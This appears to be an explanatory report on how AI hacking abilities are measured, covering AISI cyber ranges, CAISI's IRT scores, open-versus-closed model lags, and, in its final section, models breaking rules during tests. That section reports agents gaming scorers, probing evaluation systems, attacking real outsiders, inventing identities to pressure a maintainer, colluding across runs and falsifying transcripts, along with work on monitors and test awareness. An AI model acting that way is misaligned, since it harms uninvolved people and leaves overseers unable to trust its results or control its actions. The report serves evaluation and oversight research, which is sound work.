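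A tester who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% would need about 42 runs per model. At around $425 a run, that would cost nearly $18,000 for Mythos Preview. A government institute can afford that, so time is probably the tighter limit. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. At a median of 15.4 hours per run, AISI could fit about six consecutive runs into those four days, so it must have run several at once, each presumably on its own copy of the network.

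Step counts give more information from the same ten attempts, so they are the better measure for comparing two models that both usually fail.

A dozen runs are enough to tell two models apart when the difference is large. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did. Even if Sol had made only five attempts, two equally good models would produce a split that extreme in only about one in 6,000 comparisons. Counting the lost twelfth run as a failure would not change this conclusion, since it would only lower Astra's success rate to 92%.

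More attempts at The Last Ones would not show how a model would do on another company's network, just as repeated runs at a single CTF task do not show how it would do on other tasks. Only a few ranges are available for estimating how much results vary between networks, and different sets of models have attempted them, so AISI left the ranges out of its time horizon estimates.

Other researchers have also found that results vary widely from run to run. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, describes several open ranges that outsiders can use to repeat the tests. Leading systems in mid-2026 completed a fair share of the attack tasks, but they missed less visible entry points and struggled with the lengthy work that follows a first break-in.

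### Easier and harder than a real network

The early ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It could scan every machine at full speed or try thousands of passwords, which would quickly attract attention in a well-run company. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

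RAND argues that cyber evaluations need active defenders for this reason. In April, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time response to incidents. In May, it was working on adding active defences. Zero Energy has the protective software, which works automatically, but no person or AI system watched the network or responded to what the models did. The results therefore don't show whether the Astra models could have avoided detection or kept their access for long.

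That gap matters more for slow attacks than for fast ones. A security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run and nearly two days for GPT-6 Astra. In *AgentCyberRange*, some agents altered their attack code to get past a machine's defences, but agents facing such defences also left warning signals. Those tests predate the Astra models, which may be stealthier, although AISI's test provided no incentive for stealth.

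Several other conditions made Zero Energy easier than its designers had intended. One was a mistake in the range's router settings, which let the models disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and the servers that control accounts without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI treats this as a position of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The models still had no login details, but the test, like the earlier ranges, now mainly measured how well they could move through a network rather than break into one.

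AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on the virtual machines it used. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in a part of memory that an intruder cannot read even after taking over the machine. Its absence is significant because the goal of the test is to steal an administrator's password hash. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so they were at least two months out of date when tested in November.

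None of this explains why Sol failed, if it attacked the network in the same state. The head start makes the Astra models' success less impressive in absolute terms, but it barely affects the comparison among the three models. It also weakens the claim that the network had no easy way in. The builders did not deliberately create a route, but they accidentally left part of one, much as administrators of real networks do.

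Zero Energy's network is small and has no cloud systems, real users or forgotten old machines. AISI acknowledges that having no cloud services is unusual today. A larger network gives an attacker more to search through, but also more chances to find a careless employee or a server that nobody has updated for years. A newly built network that experts have reviewed may well be harder to enter than the average company's. Chen (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Yicai that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, even likely, that the latest models could break into some British organisations' networks, given the standard of security the NCSC usually sees.

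### The results as a lower bound

AISI wants readers to treat the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The models received a goal and a set of tools, then worked alone. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the model could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It expects the models to be capable of more than the test could show. Every GPT-6.2 Astra run succeeded, so the test did not show where that model starts to fail.

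This reading is compatible with the list of limits because the two concern different quantities. The results are a lower bound on what the models can do in an environment like Zero Energy with the safeguards off and nobody watching, but the success rate against a defended company could be higher or lower. A team that disconnects a suspicious machine within an hour might stop most of these attacks. But a model told to stay hidden might adapt, and many organisations have no such team.

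AISI notes that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If the Astra results are treated as a lower bound on ability, Sol's score of zero should be too. The difference between the two generations may therefore partly reflect how much help a model needs to succeed, although a change from no successes to success in every attempt leaves little doubt that the newer models are much better.

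### Little room above a perfect score

After models solved the Zero Energy range, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on 1 December, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The first models to solve it did so in every completed run, so the range went from too hard to too easy without giving any model an intermediate score.

The Last Ones was much more informative than Zero Energy because it measured partial progress. AISI's paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and their step counts differed clearly long before any of them could finish the attack. Zero Energy has no planted route, so it has no ready-made list of steps, and its published results count only complete attacks. A Sol run that came close to the administrator's password hash would count the same as one that never got past the first machine.

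Time and cost can still distinguish models at the top of the scale. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less per success. However, time depends partly on the speed of the developer's servers, and cost on its prices. Token counts are a steadier measure, although different developers' models divide text into tokens differently. Once a model can take over a network for $168, a fall to $100 would matter much less to most attackers than the difference between failing and succeeding.

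AISI can still use Zero Energy to see when other models catch up. All three models that have attempted it came from OpenAI, but AISI expects to test other developers' models. Until it does, nobody can tell from these results whether the Astra models are ahead of Anthropic's or Google's, or by how much. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones don't help, because that range was much weaker and AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is.

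AISI plans to give the next version two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. This would allow it to measure breaking in separately from moving around inside, which the router mistake mixed together. Active defenders would make the range even harder, but their reactions would also make results vary more between runs, so AISI would need more attempts to measure each model. Once the network changes, the November results will no longer provide a baseline, so AISI would have to run GPT-6.2 Astra again on the new version to compare it with later models.

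## Combining many tests into one score, and measuring a lag in months

Two tests of the same skill can rank the same models in opposite orders. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on two hacking benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, where models attack web applications with known flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 42.2%. On Cybench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and gpt-oss scored 49.5%. CAISI did not combine the results into one score.

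A simple average would treat a point on an easy benchmark as equal to a point on a hard one. It would also require testing every model on every benchmark, which becomes impractical as testers retire old benchmarks and add new ones. By May 2026 CAISI had adopted a method that avoids both problems.

### One scale for models that took different tests

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Psychologists developed it for human exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. Model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and the model's chance of success is the logistic function of the difference:

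*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)))

The odds that model *i* succeeds at task *j*, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e^(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ), where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability and *δ*ⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. If models A and B attempt the same task, dividing A's odds by B's cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(*θ*_A − *θ*_B), so the ratio between their odds is the same on every task.

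This makes it possible to compare models that have no task in common. In an invented example, model C attempts two sets of tasks and solves 50% of the first and 10% of the second. Its odds of solving a task fall from 1 to 1/9, so the second set is nine times harder, assuming that tasks within a set are equally hard. Model A attempts only the first set and solves 70%, which gives it 2.33 times C's odds. Model B attempts only the second set and solves 20%, which gives it 2.25 times C's odds. A and B are therefore almost equally able, although their scores are 50 percentage points apart.

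CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once by finding the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The May fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. For hacking, CAISI also includes old results from Cybench and CVE-Bench, which connect earlier models to those tested on CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench.

These connections are reliable only if the runs are fair. If model C solved only 10% of the second set because it refused half the tasks, the fit would overestimate both the difficulty of that set and the ability of model B. CAISI gave all models the same scaffolds and token budgets to keep such distortions small.

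IRT can also fill in missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used the fitted difficulties to estimate a score of 32% for the full set. This is a sensible way to save money, but the estimate assumes that the IRT model is right, so it isn't evidence for the IRT model.

### The point scale

CAISI stretches the abilities so that a 400-point difference multiplies the odds of success by ten. (Its May evaluation describes the same scale as a threefold increase for every 200 points, since the square root of ten is about 3.2.) Chess ratings use the same spacing, and CAISI calls its scores "IRT-estimated Elo" after the chess system. For two models with scores *S*_A and *S*_B,

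odds of A / odds of B = 10^((*S*_A − *S*_B)/400)

Only differences matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model and every task would leave all the predictions unchanged.

In May 2026, CAISI's overall scores were 1260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Claude Opus 4.6, 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 would solve 61% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and 99% of the time one that it solves 90% of the time, so the same difference in scores produces a much larger gap in success rates on the harder task.

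These scores give equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so the factor of 14 is not an estimate of how much better GPT-5.5 is at hacking. CAISI fits cyber scores separately, using only the cyber benchmarks, according to its July assessment of GLM-5.2. Cyber scores and overall scores are therefore on different scales, and subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

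The precision of a score depends on how well the difficulty of the tasks suits the model. In this kind of fit, a task contributes information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. If the difficulties are known, the standard error in points is roughly

174 / √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*))

where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. For 285 tasks that a model solves half the time, this gives about 21 points. For 285 tasks that it solves 99% of the time, it gives about 103 points. A saturated benchmark therefore adds little to a combined score, however many tasks it contains.

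### A single ability

The biggest assumption is that one number describes a model's ability across all the tests. CAISI's results fit that assumption poorly. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer were about 4.4 times as high. On FrontierScience, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 79% and 74%, so its odds were 1.3 times as high. On one mathematics contest, both models scored 96%.

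All these ratios are below 14. This is partly expected, because a benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does, which brings their average scores closer together. But this effect would have to be much stronger in science than in abstract reasoning to explain the difference between 1.3 and 4.4. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in some subjects and far behind in others, so its 800 points don't describe its performance well in either group.

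Separate cyber scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on one hacking test and lost to it on another, and a single ability score can't reproduce that. Writing a browser exploit and taking over a company network also require different skills.

CAISI's version of IRT also assumes that all tasks are equally informative. A common alternative gives each task its own slope *a*ⱼ:

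*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)))

Success on a task is good evidence of a strong model if the task has a steep slope, but weak evidence if the slope is shallow. CAISI uses the same slope for every task because the simpler statistical model is easier to fit and still predicts results well, but it cannot give less weight to a faulty task. If a missing file makes a challenge impossible, the fit treats the challenge as extremely difficult. If a challenge's solution is in the training data of recent models, their success on it counts as ability.

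Equally weighted domains still have unequal influence. A question that a model answers correctly 96% of the time carries about a sixth as much information as one it answers correctly 32% of the time. The leading models' near-perfect mathematics results therefore do little to distinguish them, and the harder domains largely determine their ranking.

The Cyber ECI, a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI, covers more tests than CAISI's cyber score, but the tests were run under less uniform conditions. Epoch AI took its roughly fifteen benchmarks from AISI's charts, developers' system cards and public leaderboards. Some of the scores are success rates for single attempts, while others count a success in any of up to 16 attempts. Epoch AI also has to estimate the highest score a model could achieve on each benchmark. It set that ceiling at 65% for ExploitGym because the benchmark's designers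 thought only 60% to 70% of the flaws allowed code execution. Any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

### Why testers measure the gap between open and closed models

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's weights, because anyone may already have a copy. Open weights also have benefits. AISI notes that they let users keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and study how it works.

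In AISI's tests, the models best at hacking have always been closed. The capability lag is the number of months between the release of a leading model and the release of a later model that matches it. It is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before attackers can run a model comparable to today's best closed one without safeguards. AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured.

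### From a score to a number of months

Matching is the simplest way to estimate a lag. The tester finds an earlier model with about the same score and counts the months between the two releases. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag was about eight months.

A trend line uses more of the data. If the leading models' scores follow the line *S* = *a* + *b* · *t*, where *t* is the release date, the line reaches a given score *S* at the date (*S* − *a*)/*b*. For a model released at *t*₁,

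lag = *t*₁ − (*S* − *a*)/*b*

CAISI draws one line for American models and another for Chinese ones. Each line includes only models that beat every earlier model from the same country. In the July assessment, the lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first leading reasoning model. The horizontal distance between the lines is the typical American lead. CAISI also put that lead at roughly eight months in May.

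One unusual model or an accident of release dates can distort a lag measured by matching. A trend line is less sensitive to these, but it assumes steady progress, and CAISI's scores suggest that progress was uneven. If GPT-5 stands at about 800 points, the level of DeepSeek V4 Pro, American models gained about 200 points in the six months up to Opus 4.6, or about 33 a month. They then gained 261 points in the roughly two and a half months from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, or about 100 a month. A 460-point gap equals 14 months of progress at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one.

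CAISI's published margin for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 28 points either way, which is less than a month of progress even at the slower rate. The choice of tests and the method for converting points into months matter much more than the chance variation this margin covers.

The tester also has to choose where to stop counting. AISI counts from the earlier model's release to the later model's, so a lag doesn't change after the later model comes out. Counting back from the present instead measures how old the best freely available ability is today. That lag grows by a month every month and drops only when a better open-weight model appears.

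### The estimates

AISI based its July estimate on the time between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the earlier models it matched in performance. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, about four months after Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which it matched on short tasks, and almost seven months after Opus 4.5, which it matched on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on short tasks. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

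That summary slightly understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag. On The Last Ones, the lag must have been more than seven months, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and was not among the leading models at hacking.

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months. This agreement with AISI is encouraging because the two bodies used different tasks. On overall ability, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months.

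Epoch AI's estimate for hacking dates from October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171.

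Lyptus Research used time horizons on 291 tasks and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also found that time horizons had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, these figures imply that the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three new ranges with stronger defences than the early ones, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while freely available models had become more capable. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

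*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives its earlier estimate, from October 2025, as about three months.

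| Source and date | Later model | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months, from its match with GPT-5.2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months, from its match with Opus 4.6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Up to 7 months |
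| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Open models | Hacking time horizons | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open-weight models | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months, counted back from October |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | 4 months to its release, 5 to its weights |
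| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

### Why they differ

CAISI's lag of eight months and AISI's of four to seven are the figures most likely to appear side by side, but they measure different things. CAISI's figure covers five domains, including hacking. CAISI also compares American models with Chinese ones, while AISI compares open models with closed ones. In practice the two comparisons overlap, because the leading Chinese models in these tests have been open-weight. But an American open-weight model such as Ergo would count as American in CAISI's comparison and as open in AISI's.

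The shorter lags reported in July reflect a newer model as well as a different method. When CAISI reported a lag of eight months in May, the strongest Chinese model it had tested was DeepSeek V4 Pro. By July, both bodies had tested GLM-5.2, which was clearly better at hacking.

Epoch's estimate of six to seven months looks longer than the other estimates for hacking mainly because Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was available by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed what it could do. Measured from release to release, the lag would be at most about four months behind GPT-5.5, or five and a half behind GPT-5.4, which is well within AISI's range. Measuring this way also removes most of the apparent contradiction between Epoch's figures, which seem to show open models further behind in hacking than overall, and CAISI's finding that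 GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

Epoch's range of "six to seven" months could also mislead, because it comes from the dates of the models on either side of GLM-5.3 and is not a margin of error. Using the same index, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

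Epoch's four-month lag for general ability may also be closer to CAISI's eight months than it seems. Epoch put the average gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 led. The two organisations may have measured gaps of similar size and converted them into months differently, though Epoch's figure is an average over several models.

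The choice of which earlier model to compare against can shift a lag estimate by months. AISI's December comparison starts from Mythos 5 in June, but Epoch describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. If those two models score about the same on the three new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level that was first available six or seven months earlier. The right starting date also depends on who needs the warning, because the useful period began after April for defenders outside that group of partners.

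Uneven effort by testers can also affect the lag. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. To check whether the token budget mattered, it repeated its short-task comparison with 50 million tokens per task and the full suite of 96 tasks. Both open models still matched the same closed ones. CAISI tested closed models without system-level safeguards, as is usual, so their scores include abilities that ordinary customers could not use.

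### Objections to CAISI's figure

CAISI, a US government body, found Chinese models far behind American ones, so it could be accused of choosing convenient tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models only two months older. CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also kept two of the nine private, which reduced the risk of contamination.

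Committing to a set of tests in advance answers the charge for one evaluation, but the set changes over time. By July, CAISI had added ExploitBench to its hacking tests, and its benchmarks no longer included any test of abstract reasoning, such as ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed badly. CAISI's overall lags of eight months in May and six in July therefore reflect somewhat different mixes of skills, and the change in tests could explain part of the apparent narrowing. The separate cyber match does not have this problem.

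Cloutier and colleagues object to measuring all generations of models with a single set of benchmarks, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". IRT addresses part of this objection, since a model from 2024 does not need to have taken a test from 2026 as long as the results of other models link the two. But the skills that testers measure have also changed, from competition puzzles on Cybench to browser exploits on ExploitBench, and a trend line through several years of cyber scores treats them as a single ability.

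IRT also needs enough different tests to separate a model's ability from the peculiarities of one benchmark. This is a limitation when a result depends on ExploitBench alone, as it did in the preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that CAISI (2026) published with AISI.

Even an accurate lag would be an uncertain forecast, because all of these estimates measure gaps that open-weight models have already closed. AISI warned in July that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that matching them took about as long as closing earlier gaps, but nobody yet knows whether the same will be true of GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy.

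A lag in months also leaves out price. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The gap was much wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for DeepSeek's lower skill on tasks it solves only occasionally.

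A model that lags behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

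## Rule-breaking by models during tests, and what it does to the scores

The scores behind these trends and lags can be misleading because models sometimes capture a flag by taking a prohibited shortcut instead of doing the task the test designers intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that every model it examined attempted such shortcuts. CyberScoop lists the five models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

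### How AISI counted the attempts

AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes to reach its goal in a way the task should not allow. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive. Hacking tasks need such a definition because the assignment is to break into systems, and only the scope separates permitted break-ins from prohibited ones. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

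A second AI model, the monitor, read the full record of each run and marked whether the tested model had cheated. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The published rate, which AISI treats as a lower bound, is the percentage of runs with at least one detected attempt to cheat, successful or not. For GPT-5.4 it was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the monitor caught 80% of the runs with such attempts and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6%.

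Cheating rates differed between models but did not consistently rise or fall with their ability. AISI infers that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability. This is plausible, but five models from two developers are limited evidence. The models also took different shortcuts. Some searched for published solutions, some attacked systems other than the target, and some probed the evaluation software for the answer.

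Questioning the models afterwards did not reliably reveal their attempts to break the rules, which they described as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, often did not mention the shortcut. In other cases, a model reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### Scoring a run that used a shortcut

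The skill a model demonstrates by taking a shortcut depends on the shortcut. Copying a published solution shows that it can search the web, while breaking into the machine running the test may be harder than the task itself. A real attacker could also use any route that worked, whether or not the test's designers intended it. But neither shortcut shows that the model has the skill the task was built to measure, such as breaking an encryption scheme.

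Suppose that *s* of a model's *n* runs succeed by the intended route and *c* succeed by a shortcut. A tester can count the shortcuts as successes, count them as failures or leave those runs out:

(*s* + *c*)/*n*, *s*/*n* or *s*/(*n* − *c*)

The table applies all three rules to two invented models with 100 runs each. Model A solves 40 tasks properly and 10 by a shortcut, and model B solves 45 properly and 1 by a shortcut.

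| Treatment of shortcuts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as successes | 50% | 46% |
| Counted as failures | 40% | 45% |
| Left out | 44.4% | 45.5% |

Model A leads under the first rule and trails under the other two. Counting shortcuts as failures assumes model A would have failed all ten tasks by the intended route, so 40% is the lowest its proper pass rate could be. Leaving the runs out assumes it would have solved those tasks about as often as the rest, which is probably too generous, since models seem to take shortcuts most often when a task is very hard. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and repeat the runs, if the tester has time.

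The choice can change real scores considerably. On ExploitGym, the AI judge rejected about 30% of Mythos Preview's apparent successes. Shortcuts can inflate pooled scores more than averages. A shortcut that works in 10% of runs adds at most 10 points to an average, but if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, that shortcut alone would produce a score of about 41%. Failed shortcuts can also lower a score, because they use up part of the token budget.

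AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, has caught every successful shortcut. It doesn't say in the July post whether it scores those runs as failures or excludes them. The review takes time. AISI also warns that in the worst case cheating can invalidate results entirely, and cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

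A model can take an unplanned route without cheating. The Astra models benefited from a router mistake on Zero Energy, but they were attacking the network that AISI had told them to attack. It is reasonable to count those runs as successes and report the mistake alongside them.

### The incidents of summer 2026

A week after AISI published its analysis, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

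In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' filters switched off, so the agents had not escaped from their sandbox.

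AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to complete their task. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the error doesn't fully explain their behavior. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary.

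The incident also made the runs less reliable as measurements. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents on the same challenge found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and the usual error margins are valid only if they are. Resetting every virtual machine between runs does not remove what an agent has left on someone else's website.

OpenAI's incident, earlier in July, was much larger. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had begun communicating, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety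 organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could redact non-public information.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

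Two of the findings show weaknesses in common safeguards on scores. The agents worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks, so a correct flag no longer proved success. They also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, and reviewers who read transcripts to look for shortcuts need them to be accurate. The agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

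The most striking case in AISI's July analysis also arose from an impossible task. A model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service. Faulty tasks lower the pass rate, because no model can solve them as intended, and they also seem to encourage shortcuts.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It then made three changes with support from the NCSC, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

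Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Staff must now justify it for a particular test. AISI had previously relied on general security alerts, but it introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. It also redesigned its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and added checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

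These changes make the tests safer but less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. An agent without it can't download a missing tool or look up how an unfamiliar product works. The Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, so internet access isn't always necessary, but a model that fails offline might have succeeded online. Removing access could also make scores more accurate, because an offline agent can't look up a published solution.

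Comparisons with earlier range results now need care. For example, an older model might finish a range in 60% of runs with internet access but only 40% without it. If a newer model finished 60% of runs offline, the published figures would be equal, even though the newer model was 20 points better under the same conditions. AISI could establish this only by rerunning the older model under the new rules, and even a 20-point gap would be hard to detect with ten or so runs per model.

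If a live monitor stops a run, the tester must decide whether to count the run as a failure or exclude it from the sample, as with runs in which the model takes a shortcut. Counting a mistaken stop as a failure would penalise the model for the monitor's error, and mistakes are likely when legitimate and prohibited actions both look like hacking.

The pause also had the drawback of lasting about two months. Time horizons would have grown by about a third in that period at the rate AISI estimated in February.

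### Models that recognise a test

AISI could not establish how far the agents in its incident understood that their targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real but still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this at AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They resumed Mythos 5's work from a summary of its progress, and added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. With about four statements, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added an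 instruction not to attack to the summary, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's weak arguments always supported the conclusion that let it carry on. In some answers, it cited the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. The evidence for the pattern is strong, but the explanation is less certain because AISI knows little about how Anthropic trained the model.

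A second experiment used 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure propensity, meaning what a model does without being asked. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
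| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Some of the low rates may understate the models' tendency to attack. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its transcript before reaching the end of the test in 153 of its 200 runs.

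These rates can be too high or too low if models recognize that they are being tested. A model that treats the environment as fake may attack more freely than it would outside a test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for the others. Astra's 32% may therefore be higher than its rate would be on a real network, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

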